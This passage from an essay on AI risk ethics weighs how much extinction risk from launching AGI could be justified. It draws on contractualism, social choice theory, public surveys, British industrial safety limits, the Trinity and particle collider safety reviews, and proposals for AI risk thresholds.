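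| Choice | Rosa's expected years | Tom's expected years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Launch at 10% risk | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Launch at 25% risk | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Launch at 50% risk | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Launch at 87.5% risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |

At a 50% risk, the total rises from 70 years to 80, but Tom loses 20 years and Rosa gains 30. Anyone who looks only at the total should launch at any risk below about 56%.

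Economists sometimes defend such a policy by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Rosa can't give Tom any of her years, though. She could give him money, but she would have to pay before the launch, because they will both be dead if it fails.

How serious this conflict is depends on how much Rosa and Tom would gain from success. If success gave both of them Bostrom's 1,400 years, Rosa's break-even risk would be 99.3% and Tom's would be 95.7%, so they would agree about nearly every launch anyone might propose. Discounting brings the disagreement back. At 3% a year, and assuming a constant yearly risk of death for each of them, Rosa's break-even risk is about 76% and Tom's is about 34%.

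### Who is worse off

Many social welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes for a whole society, give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours launching sooner than his other models suggest, because the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to hurry. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is smaller for average remaining years, because poor countries have younger populations, but he says that people there still have fewer years left on average.

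Whether Rosa or Tom is worse off depends on what one counts. Rosa has fewer years left, while Tom has had fewer years so far. Bostrom thinks years lived so far are the wrong measure. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He finds it more plausible to count total lifespan, and on that measure Rosa and Tom are equal, since both would die at 80. In rich countries, he thinks people around 80 have the shortest total lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Counting total lifespan would therefore still tend to favour an earlier launch in those countries.

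The "full cup" view holds that years beyond about seventy add very little, which changes the answer completely. On this view, Rosa has almost nothing at stake. Tom has 50 important years to lose and none to gain, so any risk is too much for him unless the launch would also make his life better.

Bostrom's argument from priority assumes that badly off people would share in the benefits, but his paper sets aside the question of who would get them. If new treatments reached poor countries twenty years after rich ones, a sick man in Niger would take the full risk on launch day and would probably die before he saw any benefit. Priority for the worse off would then be a reason to delay, or to make fair access a condition of launching.

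Where the extra weight enters the calculation also matters, because it can determine whether concern for the worst off supports more risk or less. One common way to give priority is to take the square root of each person's years before adding them up, so that a tenth year counts for more than a sixtieth. If we apply this to the years that Rosa and Tom can expect beforehand, the break-even risk rises from 56% to 63%, because the launch improves Rosa's poor prospects. If we apply it to the years they actually end up with, the break-even risk falls to 39%, because immediate death, the worst result for both of them, weighs more heavily.

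### What each person could reject

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that doesn't add up people's gains and losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. We test a principle by comparing individuals' complaints one at a time. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. However many viewers are watching, none of them has a complaint as serious as his, so the station must stop the broadcast.

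This counts heavily against risking anyone's life just to make billions of people slightly richer. It counts less clearly against developing AGI to produce medicine, because Rosa can also complain about dying.

If we compare prospects before the launch, Tom would lose 20 expected years from launching at a 50% risk, and Rosa would lose 30 from never launching, so Rosa has the stronger complaint. If we add a second twenty-year-old, the total is 130 expected years without a launch and 120 with one, so anyone who adds up the years should refuse. But Rosa would still have the strongest individual complaint, even against a thousand people in Tom's position. Contractualists can therefore permit a gamble that a utilitarian would reject, unless they give extra weight to Tom's complaint because a failed launch would kill him, whereas without a launch Rosa would die of natural causes.

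James Lenman's *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008) and Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) both defend judging risks by people's prospects beforehand. In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 of them would die. Any parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose the second vaccine. But if we judge by outcomes, each child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the doctors would have to use the first vaccine.

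In his 1998 book, Scanlon was closer to judging by outcomes. He thought that the low probability of a harm did not weaken the victim's complaint, but did affect how much care people had to take to avoid causing it. On this view, Tom's complaint is the loss of 60 years whether the risk is 1% or 50%, but a developer would have to take more precautions against the larger risk. The rule about precautions is sensible, but the complaints are less helpful for deciding whether to launch, because Rosa has one too. She loses 70 years if nobody allows a launch that would have succeeded.

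One problem with judging by prospects is that it favors the lottery that kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, since the lottery slightly improves the average person's prospects. Frick responds by examining a plan stage by stage and asking whether people could justify each step to everyone when they take it. After the draw, the losers know who they are, and they can reasonably reject being killed for the winners' sake. A launch that will kill either everyone or nobody has no such stage. This explains why the lottery seems worse than a launch with the same expected deaths, but it doesn't make the launch acceptable, since Tom can still reject a 50% risk because it worsens his prospects.

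### Hansson's conditions

Hansson allows an exception to the right not to be exposed to risk when the risk comes from a fair system that benefits the people exposed. *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) sets stricter conditions for this exception. The risk must be part of a social practice that aims at justice and works to the exposed person's advantage, and she must in fact accept the practice by using its advantages. She must also have as much influence over the risk as everyone in her position could have without destroying the benefits that justify it.

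Road traffic meets these conditions reasonably well. Drivers endanger one another about equally, nearly everyone uses the roads, and voters can get a speed limit lowered. If a private laboratory in California launched AGI, the risk to a farmer in Mali would not meet them all. The farmer poses no comparable danger to the laboratory's staff. He may or may not benefit from AGI, and using a chatbot to check the price of millet does not mean he has accepted a risk of extinction. He has no influence over the launch. Yet extinction would kill him as surely as the head of the laboratory, so by Hansson's last condition the two should have an equal say.

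A private launch clearly fails these conditions at present. An international decision could come much closer to meeting them if countries without an AI industry had a real vote. The conditions do not require zero risk. Their weak point is the word "advantage", because applying it means comparing the farmer's prospects with and without AGI, and people will disagree about that comparison. The condition about influence is easier to apply, since people can check who had a vote without agreeing on how good AGI would be.

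### No neutral way to add up preferences

A public decision still has to combine Rosa's preferences with Tom's. The economist John Harsanyi seemed to have found the right way in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He made three assumptions. Each person's preferences follow the rules of expected utility, society's preferences follow them too, and if every person is indifferent between two options, so is society. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

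*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights given to each person's utility, so it falls short of proving utilitarianism. The unit on a person's utility scale is arbitrary, like the unit of temperature. If one unit is a year of life for both Rosa and Tom, equal weights give a break-even risk of 56%. If one unit is instead whatever each of them already has, Rosa's 10 years and Tom's 60 both count as 1. Success is then worth 8 to Rosa and 1.33 to Tom, and equal weights give a break-even risk of 79%. To choose between these scales, someone must judge how much a year matters to each of them. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in another person's place, which is plausible, but two careful people might reach different judgments.

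Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in a 1967 comment on the theorem. If two equally sick patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to one of them, although either way one patient lives and the other dies. A society that follows the rules of expected utility, and doesn't mind which patient lives, can't prefer the coin toss. A society that cares about fair chances therefore has a good reason to break those rules.

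Harsanyi also assumed that people agree on the probabilities. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Philippe Mongin showed that if people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, in general no consistent social preference of Savage's kind can respect their unanimous preferences without adopting one person's view. Even a unanimous preference can rest on mistaken beliefs. Suppose two rival states are each 90% sure of winning a race to AGI, and each values winning at 1 and losing at −2. Each expects a gain of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so both want to race. But racing is worthwhile only for a state whose chance of winning is above two-thirds, which can't be true of both, so they agree only because at least one of them greatly overestimates its chance.

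Majority voting can fail to give any answer. For example, three equal groups of voters might disagree about whether to launch AGI now, wait, or ban it permanently. The first prefers launching now, then waiting, then a ban. The second prefers waiting, then a ban, then launching now. The third prefers a ban, but would rather launch now than wait because it fears that a careless rival would get there first. Two of the three groups therefore prefer launching now to waiting, two prefer waiting to a ban, and two prefer a ban to launching now. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) proved that no method of turning rankings into a social decision avoids every problem of this kind while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions.

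None of these methods settles whether possible future people count. Harsanyi's sum runs over a fixed list of people, but extinction changes who is on the list. Maximising total utility and maximising average utility always lead to the same choice when the list is fixed, but they can lead to different choices when the number of people varies, because a longer future with slightly worse lives can have a higher total and a lower average. Someone has to decide whom to count before adding anything up, and people who might never exist can't be asked. One compromise is to count them only as far as people now alive want humanity to continue. That gives them some protection, but they would lose it if people stopped caring whether humanity continues.

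### Writing rights into the utility function

A defender of Savage can accept nearly everything said so far, because a result in Savage's theory may include anything the chooser cares about. "Tom dies of old age" and "Tom dies in a gamble he refused" can be different results with different utilities, so the calculation can account for a concern for consent or fair chances.

This works mathematically. Tom's break-even risk of 25% balances a gain of 20 years if the launch succeeds against a loss of 60 if it fails. If years lost in a gamble he refused count three times as much as other years, the loss becomes 180, and the break-even risk falls to 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. If they count infinitely more, no risk is acceptable, and the objection applies again that this would paralyse ordinary life.

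If any objection to a launch can be added to the utility function, a model that counts only years of life or consumption can't show that expected utility favours launching, because it may have left out something important. Consistency also rules out very few choices, so the theory gives little basis for criticising them. The disagreement is then about what belongs in the utility function. People can give reasons for and against including consent, which they can't do for a mere taste.

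A subjectivist could consistently deny that anything *ought* to be in the function and say that some people just happen to care about consent. But this view gives a developer no defence against a majority that bans AGI, because the majority would also be acting on its own preferences and the developer could not call that a mistake.

### What people say they would accept

Häggström guessed that ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for very long lives. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, 933 Australians answered a similar question. According to Noetel's summary in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Bostrom's go/no-go model gives a break-even risk of 33% for those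 20 years alone. Häggström's guess was partly right, but half is not a large majority, and the offer was much smaller than a thousand years.

Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, also reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and that even 50-year delays had majority support. He describes the choice by mentioning the fall in risk but not the people who would die during the delay. At the average death rate in Bostrom's models, about 22% of everyone now alive would die within ten years. Support might well have been lower if the question had included this figure and a reason to think that AGI would save those people.

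His headline is based on the finding that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. This is weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept, because they could ask for a high standard without giving anything up. Many people would also like cars to be as safe as planes, but they still drive. The question about climate change and longer lives is better because people had to give something up when they answered it.

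Some respondents who refused a 1% risk may also have suspected that the real risk would be higher, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Bostrom similarly argues that, in general, what people say they want can differ from what would serve their interests, because they may disagree about the risk or misjudge how good life after AGI would be.

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025, well before AI risk dominated the news in September 2026. American polls from that month covered different questions. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 US adults, conducted online by the research firm Public First between 13 and 15 September. Of the respondents, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of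 this, and 26% saw a moderate one. On whether to pause development, 48% were in favour, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% didn't know. So at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause. Their answers don't show how much risk they would accept, because "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another.

Poll answers also depend on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That result is compatible with both strong support for a temporary pause and strong opposition to a permanent ban, so neither side can use one question to show that the public agrees with it.

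If survey answers are to stand in for consent, how much people know also matters. In a poll of about 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, most people claimed at least a basic understanding of AI, but few considered themselves experts, and 44% had used it little or not at all. Limited knowledge is a reason to explain the choice carefully before asking, but not to ignore the answers, just as patients can refuse an operation without medical training.

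A larger gap is that the 933 people who answered were Australians. Australians are rich and live long lives, so on Bostrom's account they have more reason than most people to wait. A 20-year-old in Brisbane may be in Tom's position, but these answers can't show whether a sick man in Lagos, who may be in Rosa's, would take the gamble.

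## How other fields decide what risk is acceptable

Governments can't get everyone's consent to a nuclear power station or a chemical plant either, so their regulators have had to decide what risk of a fatal accident to allow. The three main ways to find an acceptable level of risk are to look at the risks people already tolerate, ask people what they would accept, or work out formally which choice has the best consequences.

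### What people already tolerate

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that trial, error and correction lead society to an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths. If so, accident statistics show how much risk people will accept. Starr estimated the benefits of various activities in dollars and compared them with the risk of death. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as the supply of electricity. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. He thought people judged other risks against the risk of death from disease.

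AGI would impose an involuntary risk on nearly everyone. If Starr's factor of 1,000 applied, a researcher who would take a 1% risk of death for the benefits of AGI should expect the public to tolerate a risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

The factor is unreliable, though. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that doubling the benefit went with about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them. Starr had only four data points for involuntary risks, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. They accepted that people care whether a risk is voluntary, but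 doubted that any simple formula describes how much.

People may also put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Starr's premise fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the first error.

### What people say they accept

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies and said whether each risk was acceptable. If it wasn't, they said how many times safer the activity would have to be.

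The participants thought most of the risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. The risks they saw in these activities had little to do with the benefits, but they considered higher risks acceptable when the benefits were greater. They also tolerated more risk for the same benefit if the risk was voluntary, familiar and under the control of the person exposed. Much of the variation in their ratings was explained by how much dread a risk inspired and how unfamiliar it was. When researchers repeated the study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, people ranked the risks in nearly the same order, and dread mattered even more.

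Extinction caused by AGI would be dreadful, unfamiliar, involuntary and beyond most people's control, so these findings suggest that people would want a very strict limit on the risk, but they don't show how strict. The original sample was small and unrepresentative, and, as with the Australian question about aviation, respondents could ask for more safety without giving anything up.

### Choosing between options

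*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) argues that people accept options, each with some risk as well as costs and benefits, rather than risks in isolation. The report, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981).

Suppose a town needs a power station. A coal plant would cost £100 million and kill ten people a year, a gas plant would cost £150 million and kill two, and a wind farm would cost £400 million and kill none. The town might reasonably choose gas, but that wouldn't make two deaths a year an acceptable risk in general. If the price of the wind farm fell to £150 million, two deaths a year would be unacceptable. If coal were the only way to keep the hospital running, the town might accept ten.

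Formal analysis, such as the models of when to launch AGI, makes this comparison explicit by listing the options, estimating their consequences and choosing the best. Its weakness is that whoever lists the options can leave one out, such as launching later. A fixed limit is less sensitive to the options, but harder for a developer to argue around.

### The British scheme

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines fixed limits with a comparison of costs and benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them. Risks below a lower limit are "broadly acceptable", and HSE doesn't usually require further reductions unless they are reasonably practicable. Between the limits, a company may go ahead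 only if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE had suggested the workers' limit in its earlier report, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. The lower limit is 1 in a million per year for both groups. For comparison, a person's total risk of death averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

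The rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and is more demanding than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year, or 0.5 expected deaths over 25 years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so a valve that removed the danger would be worth £500,000. If the valve cost £1 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the plant would probably still have to install it, because a company may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £100 million it could refuse. There is no agreed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

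The upper limit applies to large risks that remain after a company has taken every affordable precaution. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, says companies must reduce risks above this limit "almost irrespective of cost".

In practice, the upper limits on the risk Britain will tolerate rarely matter, because the risk in most industries is far below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers were killed at work, compared with a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE says it derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, so they are a poor guide to what a well-run industry can achieve.

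Other industries set risk thresholds in different units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds across industries to see what AI developers could learn from them. The UK nuclear industry uses the same figures for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but counts them per plant per year. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet flying 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would average one such failure every 20 years.

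### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk treats 50 people killed in 50 separate accidents the same as 50 killed in one explosion. Societies usually react much more strongly to the explosion. Even a few deaths together can change the law. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for companies that offer such activities, although the historical risk was low.

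To deal with large accidents, regulators use F-N curves, which show how often an accident kills *N* or more people. For example, a plant might have an accident with at least one death every 100 years, one with at least ten deaths every 2,000 years, and one with at least 50 every 10,000 years. The regulator draws a limit that falls as *N* rises, and the plant's curve has to stay below it. A simple limit has the form

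*F*(*N*) = *k*/*N*^*a*,

where *F*(*N*) is the highest permitted frequency and *k* sets how strict the limit is overall. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters.

HSE gives one point on such a curve. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit came from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers decided that they were just tolerable after improvements. HSE therefore based its limit on a political decision about one place, much as Starr's method would. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded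 the limit.

### Extending the limits to extinction

If AGI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk of dying from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. But with eight billion people alive, that means 800,000 expected deaths a year.

HSE's criterion for large accidents gives a very different limit. Fifty deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so keeping to the same expected deaths would limit its probability to 0.01 divided by eight billion, or about 1 in 800 billion per year. The two limits differ by a factor of 80 million, though both are derived from British rules about industrial accidents.

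| Starting point | Extinction risk allowed per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aviation limit, for one AI system running all year | About 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| Lower limit for a member of the public | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Criterion for 50 deaths, scaled in proportion (*a* = 1) | About 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
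| Criterion for 50 deaths, with extra aversion to disasters (*a* = 2) | About 1 in 130 billion billion | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The limits for individuals are too lax here because HSE set them for the most exposed people, such as those who live beside a plant, not for a whole population. Even the "broadly acceptable" level would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year if everyone in the world faced it. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death prevented, halving that risk would be worth £4 billion a year.

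The scaled limits have the opposite problem, because they extend a judgement about 50 deaths to an event 160 million times larger. HSE warns that the criterion may not even be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The choice of *a* changes the limit by another factor of 160 million. A straight line on a graph also can't represent HSE's belief that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely.

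The units of these limits also make them hard to apply to AGI. If 1,000 copies of an AGI ran all year and each met the aviation limit, with an independent one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 0.9% a year. A yearly limit is also ambiguous for a one-off launch. Someone could argue that 1 in 10,000 per year, added up over the 40 years people have left to live, justifies a single risk of 0.4%. And because the British criterion applies to each site separately, ten laboratories could each meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 while together exposing everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

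The fact that another industry uses a particular risk threshold, whether lenient or strict, is therefore a weak argument for using it in AI. Anyone who proposes such a threshold has to show that the reasons behind it also apply to AI. The structure of the British scheme is easier to borrow than its numbers, particularly the idea of an upper limit on risk that applies however large the benefit.

A chemical site with an extinction risk above 1 in 5,000 per year would fail HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, even with no adjustment for the far larger number of deaths. A 1% yearly risk would be 50 times that limit. A laboratory that wants to run that risk is asking for much more lenient treatment than a chemical plant gets, and it should have to explain why its benefits justify this.

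### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have occasionally had to judge whether one of their own projects might end all human life. The earliest known case came before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a chain reaction that consumed the whole atmosphere.

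Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded from well-established physics that such a reaction was unreasonable to expect. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work, but they did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their answer convincing.

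In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project. She reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, about this in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the analysis ruled the reaction out and gave no basis for any probability.

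Kent suspects that Buck quoted Compton accurately, since Compton apparently never corrected her. If so, the figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk but is still some evidence of what Compton found acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton's view is weak evidence for a general threshold, because he was one man judging a wartime decision and nearly everyone exposed to the risk did not know that anyone was considering it.

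### The collider reviews

A later case concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it consumed the Earth.

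Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that this would require four separate things, each of which physicists consider unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, causing about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, without turning it into strange matter. This evidence wouldn't apply if, for example, only collisions between gold nuclei made strangelets. The reviewers thought such assumptions implausible and relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.

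Kent objected to what physicists said about the resulting limits on the risk. He said the first version of the review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he criticised this, the reviewers refined their calculations and removed the phrase. In the revised review, they expressly decline to say what risk would be acceptable. That was scientifically proper, but it left no one in particular responsible for deciding. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

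Another group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, calculated that the risk of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and said it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound, running it that long would most likely destroy the Earth. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would also mean 120 expected deaths over ten years. Kent argued that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a risk of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected deaths are the same.

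De Rújula reportedly thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a bound and an estimate. The true risk could be far below 1 in 50 million, and Kent himself says it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He argues that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead knowing the risk was that high. This seems right, and it still allows for an argument that rests mainly on the physics, as Jaffe and colleagues said theirs did.

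Kent suggested his own limit, based on British rules on nuclear waste. Under those rules, a yearly risk of more than 1 in a million was unacceptable even when the accident would typically kill only about five people. Scaling this to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. If humanity would otherwise last another billion years at about its present size, extinction would also prevent around 10¹⁷ future lives, and counting them lowers the limit to about 1 in 10²² per year. The limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ is about 1,000 times as strict as the one scaled from HSE's criterion for 50 deaths because Kent started from a different rule.

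He partly accepted the objection that such limits ignore benefits. For the collider, he thought the comparison with 120 certain deaths already took the benefits into account, since people would not accept that many deaths in exchange for the knowledge the machine could provide. The argument doesn't transfer directly to AGI, which might save millions of lives. A government could reasonably approve a medicine that was certain to kill 120 people if it saved a million others. But a 1% risk from AGI corresponds to 80 million certain deaths, and anyone defending that risk would have to show benefits on that scale.

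Some physicists and administrators proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. His reply is good, because one danger doesn't justify adding another. The test is still far stricter than any of HSE's limits for individuals.

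Similar fears arose over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, mainly about microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. The Earth's survival alone gives only limited reassurance, because if each programme had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, it would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving them all, and nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome. The review therefore also considered other bodies, including the Sun, which has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

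Black holes made by cosmic rays would move much faster than those made in the collider and might pass through the Earth, so the reviewers also relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such black holes. The argument had changed over the years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes the physicists' assurances of 1999 as substantially mistaken, although it doesn't conclude that the LHC is dangerous.

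AGI developers have no natural evidence comparable to the survival of the Moon and neutron stars, because nothing like their experiment has happened in nature. They also lack a well-tested theory of what an AGI will do, so they need an agreed limit on risk more than the physicists did. Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in it. Nobody did this for either collider, and the people who assessed the danger at RHIC first called a bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable, then declined to name any limit.

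## Risk thresholds for AI

Several AI companies have partly followed Kent's advice by setting limits before reaching them. But most of these limits are defined by what an AI system can do rather than by how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a system can help a novice make a biological weapon, without saying what chance of an attack it would accept.

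### Computing power, capability and risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI system gets special treatment. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Developers can forecast this number before training starts. But it is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out systems that deserve a closer look.

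A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers added safeguards. Testers can measure a system's abilities, which are a better guide to danger than the computing power used. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a regulator could say that a system must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits ideal in theory, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to depend on them. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build or release.

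### Working back from a risk to a capability

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a developer needs a risk model, which describes the steps that lead from a system's abilities to the harm.

Suppose a regulator decides that an AI system may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. Intelligence agencies expect ten groups a year to attempt such an attack with the system's help, so each group's chance of success may rise by at most 1 in 100,000. Biologists estimate that a system that can explain published methods would raise it by 1 in a million, while one that can also correct laboratory mistakes would raise it by 1 in 10,000. The regulator should therefore set the capability threshold at the ability to correct laboratory mistakes. A developer could release the more capable system only if its safeguards kept out at least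 nine of the ten groups.

All of these numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If 100 groups were to try, even a system that only explained published methods would be right at the limit, and safeguards on the more capable system would have to stop 99 of them. Governments know most about malicious groups because they hold the intelligence, while companies know most about the system because they hold the test results.

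When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a capability threshold too strict if hardly anyone could misuse the system in practice. It can also hide large differences in the risk that thresholds allow. A company might require safeguards against biological weapons at a risk of 1 in 10,000 but safeguards against loss of control only at 1 in 100, without noticing, because it never expressed the two risks in the same unit.

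### Who is tempted to cheat, and where

A company that has spent a billion dollars training a system has a strong motive to find its risk acceptable, however high the risk turns out to be. A threshold set in advance makes it harder to justify a high risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), puts the choice of risk criteria at the planning stage, before anyone has identified or analysed the risks.

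A company that estimates the risk of its own AI has a motive to produce a low estimate, and AI risk estimates involve so much guesswork that it could easily do so. An estimate is still better than a bare statement that the risk is acceptable, because an outsider can check the estimate step by step.

Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single expert can steer the overall estimate. This protects against one biased expert but not against a bias they all share. If five probabilities are multiplied together and each is half what it should be, the overall estimate is 32 times too low.

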